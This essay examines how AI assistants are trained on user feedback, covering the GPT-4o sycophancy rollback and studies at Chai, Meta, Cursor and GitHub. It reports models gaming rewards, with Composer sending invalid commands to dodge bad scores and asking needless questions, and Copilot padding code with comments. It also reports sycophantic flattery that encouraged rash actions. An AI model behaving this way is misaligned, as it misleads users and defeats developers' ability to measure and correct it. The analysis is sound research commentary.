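OpenAI accidentally weakened such a restraint with a GPT-4o update that it released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and it also included changes to memory and more recent data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

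By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. It then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, gave more detail about the training and the decision to release the update.

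According to the second account, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". To see how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores flattering replies 0.2 lower than frank ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 higher. If 20% of the assistant's replies are flattering at the start and β is 0.1, the primary signal alone reduces that share to about 3%. If the thumbs signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the share falls only to 13%, which still looks like an improvement. If it gets half, the share rises to about 40%.

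OpenAI's accounts do not give the actual weights or describe any experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs signal, which would be the best way to measure the signal's effect. The company is suitably cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and writing that the feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It is reasonable to infer that people had rewarded agreement with thumbs-up and that the assistant learned from this, but the accounts do not establish how much of the shift this caused.

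Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The Meta researchers later found such an effect in a test with invented users. Adding a short user profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tried, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the update. A real user's memory file may be patchier than these profiles, and its effect may be weaker.

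Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. Automatic tests gave good results, and a small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model on the basis of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

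The decision was understandable given what the company knew. Overruling thousands of users because a few employees have a bad feeling would often be a mistake, since employees have their own tastes and may just dislike change. But the company was wrong to treat the A/B tests and the testers' concerns as evidence about the same question. The A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, while the testers were trying to judge whether it behaved well.

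OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It is unclear whether considering satisfaction over a longer period would have exposed the fault.

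### Whether return would have caught the fault

OpenAI has not said whether the usage patterns in its A/B tests included how often people came back, and its two accounts give no figures on this. The update was also public for only a few days, which was too short to tell whether people would have tired of it.

The experiments on flattery had mixed results. People were more inclined to return to a flattering chatbot than to a disapproving one. But the update made an already agreeable assistant more agreeable. The experiment on economic decisions tested that kind of change, and demand for the chatbot fell only slightly, if at all.

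In that experiment, demand seemed to fall by 1.5 percentage points from about 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same fall in the share of users who return, a company would need about 16,000 users on each version. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so it could easily have run such a test. But the company could not have identified the cause from the drop alone, and might have blamed slower replies or a rival's new product. Many people would also have kept using ChatGPT for work or out of habit, even if its compliments irritated them.

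Measuring whether users returned could also have concealed the problem. If the flattery had drawn people back, the company would have counted it as a success, as it did with the thumbs-up ratings. Asking users about their satisfaction later, as in the RLHS experiment, would help only with those who had discovered their mistake by then.

OpenAI could have tested this more quickly and directly by sending the new model messages from imaginary users who were mistaken, furious or about to do something rash, and checking whether it encouraged them more than the old version did. Someone would have to judge what a good reply is, which companies hope to avoid by counting clicks and visits. But frequent visits don't show that the advice is good. A user whom the assistant had persuaded to put their savings into a hopeless business might have returned for advice every day until the money ran out.

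## Ways to collect feedback closer to actual use

Companies can collect feedback closer to actual use by requiring people to use the assistant they pick, or by learning from what users do with its answers. Collecting enough of these choices to be useful is expensive. Data on user behaviour is cheap and plentiful, but chatbots trained or steered by it have become more quarrelsome, said goodbye too early and avoided work they might get wrong. A company can limit these problems by training on behavioural data and then studying a few thousand people closely before it releases the chatbot.

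### Choosing an assistant for a real task

In the experiment on economic decisions, researchers carried out the choices of only 1% of participants, and each choice concerned a short conversation about a problem the researchers had set. A study could make the choice matter more by letting people bring their own tasks. Suppose a tenant needs to write to a landlord who has kept her deposit. She sends the same request to two unlabelled assistants, exchanges a few messages with each, and picks one. The researchers then give her only that assistant until she has finished the letter. They vary which assistant people try first and pay everyone the same whichever they pick. At the end they ask whether she also used another chatbot, because they can't stop her from opening one on her phone.

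A careless pick would have consequences for the tenant, but she picks before she knows how the landlord will respond, so she could choose a flattering or overconfident assistant. High stakes also raise an ethical problem, since researchers should not hold someone facing eviction to an assistant that turns out to be useless. They could let each person switch once after a day's wait, so that a careless pick still has consequences, and record the switch as a further choice.

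If one assistant suggests a false threat that frightens the landlord into paying, the tenant may be delighted with it. Making the tenant's choice between assistants more realistic doesn't solve this problem, because the harm falls on the landlord, who has no say in the choice. Researchers therefore need to check separately how each assistant treats other people, and should not excuse an assistant that fails because users like it.

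The main expense is the number of participants. Suppose each person uses one of two versions and then decides whether to keep it, and the researchers want to detect a fall from 65% to 63.5%, like the one in the economic experiment. The number of independent choices they need is roughly:

Choices per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is 0.65 and *d*, the difference to detect, is 0.015. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The answer is about 15,900 choices per version, or about 16,000 if we allow for the slightly greater variation at 63.5%. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

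Asking each person for six choices reduces the number of people needed by less than a factor of six, because one person's choices tend to resemble one another. Some people keep whatever they have, and others like to try something new. If everyone stays with the same version throughout, the researchers have to multiply the number of choices they would need with one per person by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's choices. The table shows the result for six choices each.

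| Correlation between one person's choices | Choices per version | People per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15,900 | 2,650 |
| 0.1 | 23,850 | 3,975 |
| 0.3 | 39,750 | 6,625 |
| 1 | 95,400 | 15,900 |

If the correlation between a person's answers is 1, each person gives the same answer six times and the researchers learn nothing from the last five. It is better to give each person both versions at different times, because a habit of keeping things then affects both equally. But using one version may change what people think of the other.

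Letting everyone try both assistants and pick one requires even fewer participants when the preference is fairly strong. About 780 people would be enough to distinguish a 55–45 split from an even one. But side-by-side comparison can exaggerate differences, so a clear winner may be only slightly better in everyday use.

### Learning from choices or from instructions

Companies can use studies like these to learn what most users prefer. An assistant that adapts to one person could learn from that person's choices or from their written description of what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which works better.

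The researchers asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI. A bonus depended on a lottery drawn from either their own new choices or the AI's, so they had reason to choose honestly and write clearly.

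The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted.

| What Claude received | New choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude had written from the person's first 13 choices | 73% |
| The first 13 choices themselves | 74% |

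Choices beat instructions by less than half a question out of 13. But Claude could predict 65% of the answers without knowing anything about the person, so instructions added six percentage points and choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the more difficult pairs.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. People used words like "highest" and "chance", where Claude more often wrote about "expected value". Instructions still worked better than choices for 28% of people, while choices worked better for 46%. Participants were poor at telling which worked better for them. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly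 better than chance.

The scoring somewhat favours choices because it treats people's later choices as the right answer. If a man tells the agent to avoid gambles because he knows he takes too many, and then takes them again, the test counts his instructions as a failure. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. Preferences about assistants may transfer less well, since someone who wants a brief answer about train times may want a long one about a medical symptom.

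An assistant could combine the two methods by drafting a description from a person's choices and letting the person correct it. Claude's descriptions kept nearly all the predictive value of the choices. A user could also delete a line such as "prefers to be agreed with". The experiment did not test whether people's corrections would improve the descriptions.

### Rewards for replying and returning

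Companies that learn from behaviour usually do so without asking users to choose between options. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers wanted more users to come back, but measuring that takes weeks. So they trained reward models to predict two things they could observe immediately: whether the conversation continued, and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

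In an A/B test, they followed new users for 30 days. The table compares each reward model with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation would continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users, so conversation length was a poor proxy for whether users returned, even in an entertainment app. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to 13.

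Chai also trained reward models on users' star ratings, and this lengthened conversations by between 1% and 10%. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, so they did little to separate good replies from ordinary ones. Irvine and colleagues do not report how training on stars affected whether users came back, so their results don't show that behaviour is a better signal than stars for improving retention.

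More return visits were good for Chai, but not necessarily for its users. A lonely person might come back because the chatbot is pleasant company, or because it has replaced their friends. The researchers did not measure users' wellbeing or ask whether they were content with how much they used the app. Return visits are an especially weak sign of benefit for an app that people open from habit or in distress. A company that rewards return visits could reduce the risk of encouraging dependence by asking a sample of its most frequent users whether they would like to use the app less, and counting each yes against the new version.

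Rewarding a chatbot for getting a reply has a different fault. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online, to train classifiers that predict users' reactions. They then had BlenderBot write 20 messages at each turn and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Crowd workers compared these messages with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and an AI model labelled any that were controversial or unfriendly.

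| Reaction the researchers aimed for | Comparisons won minus comparisons lost | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least five words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

People may answer an insult at length, so neither a reply nor its length shows whether they are interested or angry. Crowd workers would not have caught this problem reliably, because the messages they liked best were those chosen to draw 20 words from users, and these were unfriendly more often than usual. All the published percentages for these labels are multiples of 0.5, which suggests they come from about 200 messages per version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Pang and colleagues point out a drawback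 of aiming for joy, which is that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about injustice or a user's misfortunes.

Chai's and Meta's chatbots were far weaker than current assistants, but a stronger model would not fix these faults and might be better at finding replies that provoke an answer.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta later tried a clearer sign of approval, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can put on a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a message a heart. A heart is an unprompted rating, because the user presses it to express approval, although the paper calls it implicit feedback. Users gave hearts to only about one message in 1,000.

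The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

Meta then trained three versions of its assistant. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million messages in an A/B test. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments.

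| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Training had made the assistant more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependence is most worrying. The published test results do not cover whether users returned more often or were better off.

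The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant therefore learned to end conversations that users had not finished. The most heavily trained version answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. BlenderBot's reward for getting another message had pushed it the opposite way, and neither reward measured whether users had got what they came for.

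The hearts model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely like being refused. Removing such examples from the training data helped only marginally, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. That is a sensible way to protect people whose interests users' reactions don't reflect, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

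Meta's statistics illustrate the problem of repeated choices. The company assigned users to versions at random but calculated the uncertainty as if every message came from a different person. If a few enthusiasts gave many of the hearts, the true uncertainty is larger. On the published figures, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant if this raised the variance by about 17%, whereas the 28% gain would remain significant even after an eightfold increase. The larger gain is therefore solid evidence that the training worked as intended, but the smaller one is less certain.

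### Code that users accept and keep

Coding tools offer a more informative signal, because a programmer who dislikes a suggestion can ignore or delete it. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

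0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty, the model would earn more reward by interrupting constantly. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. That is better for most people, though the improvement is smaller than readers might infer from the 28% figure.

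GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's code suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, such as a closing bracket, which is easy to accept but saves hardly any work. GitHub also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and a new model in 2025 raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

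GitHub used these measures of users' behaviour to compare finished models in A/B tests. In training, it rewarded code for quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version of the model exploited that reward by adding too many comments. Keeping users' behaviour out of the reward therefore did not prevent the model from gaming it, but it gave GitHub separate measures that the model had not trained on.

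For Copilot's next edit suggestions, GitHub reports A/B tests of three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use.

| Release | Acceptance rate | Suggestions shown | Total suggestions accepted (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | +10.0% | +17.9% | About +30% |
| May | +23.2% | −18.8% | No change |
| November | +26.5% | −24.5% | About −4.5% |

The last column combines the other two, assuming the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown. The acceptance rate rose most in November, but developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total than with the previous version, whereas in April they accepted many more. They hid suggestions less often with every release, and the largest drop was in November, at about a quarter. Someone who hates interruptions and someone who wants as much help as possible could reasonably disagree about which release was the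 biggest improvement.

In October 2026, Copilot's developers began letting users choose how eager its suggestions are, instead of relying on one default. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes the setting, which can be low, medium or high and affects both how often suggestions appear and how large they are. Users who deliberately change it are making a consequential choice, because they work with the result every day. Leaving it on medium is weaker evidence of what a user prefers, since many people never look at the settings.

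The company also combined its separate suggestion models into one in 2026. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes A/B tests after each of the two training phases. In the final version, a smaller share of suggestions appeared as "ghost text", the faint grey text that intrudes least on a programmer's work. User satisfaction still improved, according to Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026). A team that judged the model by how unobtrusive it was might have rejected it.

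Cursor has gone further and trains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, on live responses from users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this lets the company release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for part of the improvement. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

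Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor was discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began sending them on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions when an edit was risky, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the questions when monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Individual users might not have complained, since asking a question before a risky edit looks careful.

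Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition. That condition is hard to meet. For example, code with a security flaw can stay in a project for years because nobody has noticed it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become more informative as AI agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. But there will be fewer of these judgments to learn from.

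### What users give up

A company must record behaviour to learn from it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from people on Copilot's individual plans to train its models unless they opt out, as GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. The data can include the suggestions a person accepts or changes, the surrounding code, comments, file names and how the person moves around a project. GitHub does not train on private projects in storage, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while the person is working.

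GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, so users who share their data may get a better tool in return. But a person who never opens the privacy settings has not really agreed to the exchange. The exemption also skews the evidence, because it leaves out the habits of a bank's programmers while including those of a freelancer.

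Collecting feedback on personal advice would require more intrusive records. To find out whether an assistant's advice about a marriage was good, a company would have to learn what happened to the marriage. Even the BITE browser extension had to scan people's emails to time its second question. Asking a few thousand volunteers invades less privacy than tracking every user, and the volunteers know what privacy they are giving up.

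### A protocol that combines three measures

A company deciding whether to replace its assistant with a new version could collect an immediate rating, a consequential choice and a delayed judgment in one study. With 4,000 participants, it could work like this:

1. The researchers invite a random sample of users. Those who agree bring a task they would have done anyway and whose result they expect within a month.
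2. Each person sends the same request to both assistants, unlabelled and in random order, and rates the usefulness of each reply.
3. After a few more messages, each person picks the assistant they want for the rest of the task.
4. The researchers give 3,200 people the assistant they picked. For a random 800, they flip a coin instead.
5. Once the result is known, or after a month, they show the 800 their original conversation and ask what they did with the advice, how useful it was, and which assistant they would pick now.
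6. Reviewers who don't know which assistant they are reading check a random sample of conversations for false claims and harm to others.

The researchers explain the coin flip in advance, so everyone knows that their pick has a 90% chance of taking effect and has no reason to pick dishonestly. Anyone whose assistant is failing them on an important task can switch, but the researchers still count them in the group the coin assigned.

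The coin flip should make good and bad luck about equally common in the two groups of 400, so a difference between their average delayed judgments probably comes from the assistants. The researchers can also compare people who got the assistant they picked with people who did not. If both groups do equally well, the picks reflect people's taste but not which assistant helps them more.

With 4,000 picks, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 52.2–47.8 split. The delayed judgments could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations if all 800 people answered, or 0.23 if 600 did. The researchers should pay for the second answer and follow up with people who have stopped using the assistant, because those with bad results may be the least likely to respond. A serious harm that affects one user in 1,000 has a 45% chance of not occurring among 800 people, so the company would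 still need targeted safety tests.

The researchers should decide how to handle disagreements between measures before they see the results, or they will be tempted to trust whichever one makes the new version look better. The table gives one set of rules.

| Result for the new assistant | What to check | Default decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher ratings, but fewer picks | Whether length, tone or caution raised the ratings but became tiresome during the task | Keep the old assistant and stop training on those ratings |
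| Higher ratings and more picks, but worse delayed judgments | Whether people discovered errors or had worse outcomes | Keep the old assistant |
| Lower ratings, but more picks and better delayed judgments | Whether bluntness or slow replies lowered the ratings | Release the new assistant |
| More picks, with no clear difference in delayed judgments | Whether the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters | Release it, or offer both as a setting |
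| Better on all three measures, but more harm to other people | How serious the harm is and who suffers it | Do not release it until the harm is fixed |

The rules give delayed judgments priority over initial picks on accuracy and outcomes, because people have learned something since they picked. On tone and length, there may be nothing more to learn, so the pick deserves more weight. Neither measure can justify harm to people who took no part in the study.

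Someone might object that these rules let researchers overrule adults who know what they like. This objection is strongest when people pick a cheerful assistant that turns out to be slightly less useful but harms nobody else. The company could then describe the difference and let users decide. The objection is weaker when people picked the assistant because they believed false claims.

A study like this takes more than a month and yields far too few judgments to train an assistant, so it would not fit into Cursor's five-hour cycle. A company would run it before major changes in behaviour and continue to train on ratings, hearts or accepted code in between. The results could also improve that training by showing which of these signals predict delayed judgments. If thumbs-up ratings predicted them for programming questions but not for relationship advice, the company could keep those ratings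 in the reward only for programming questions.
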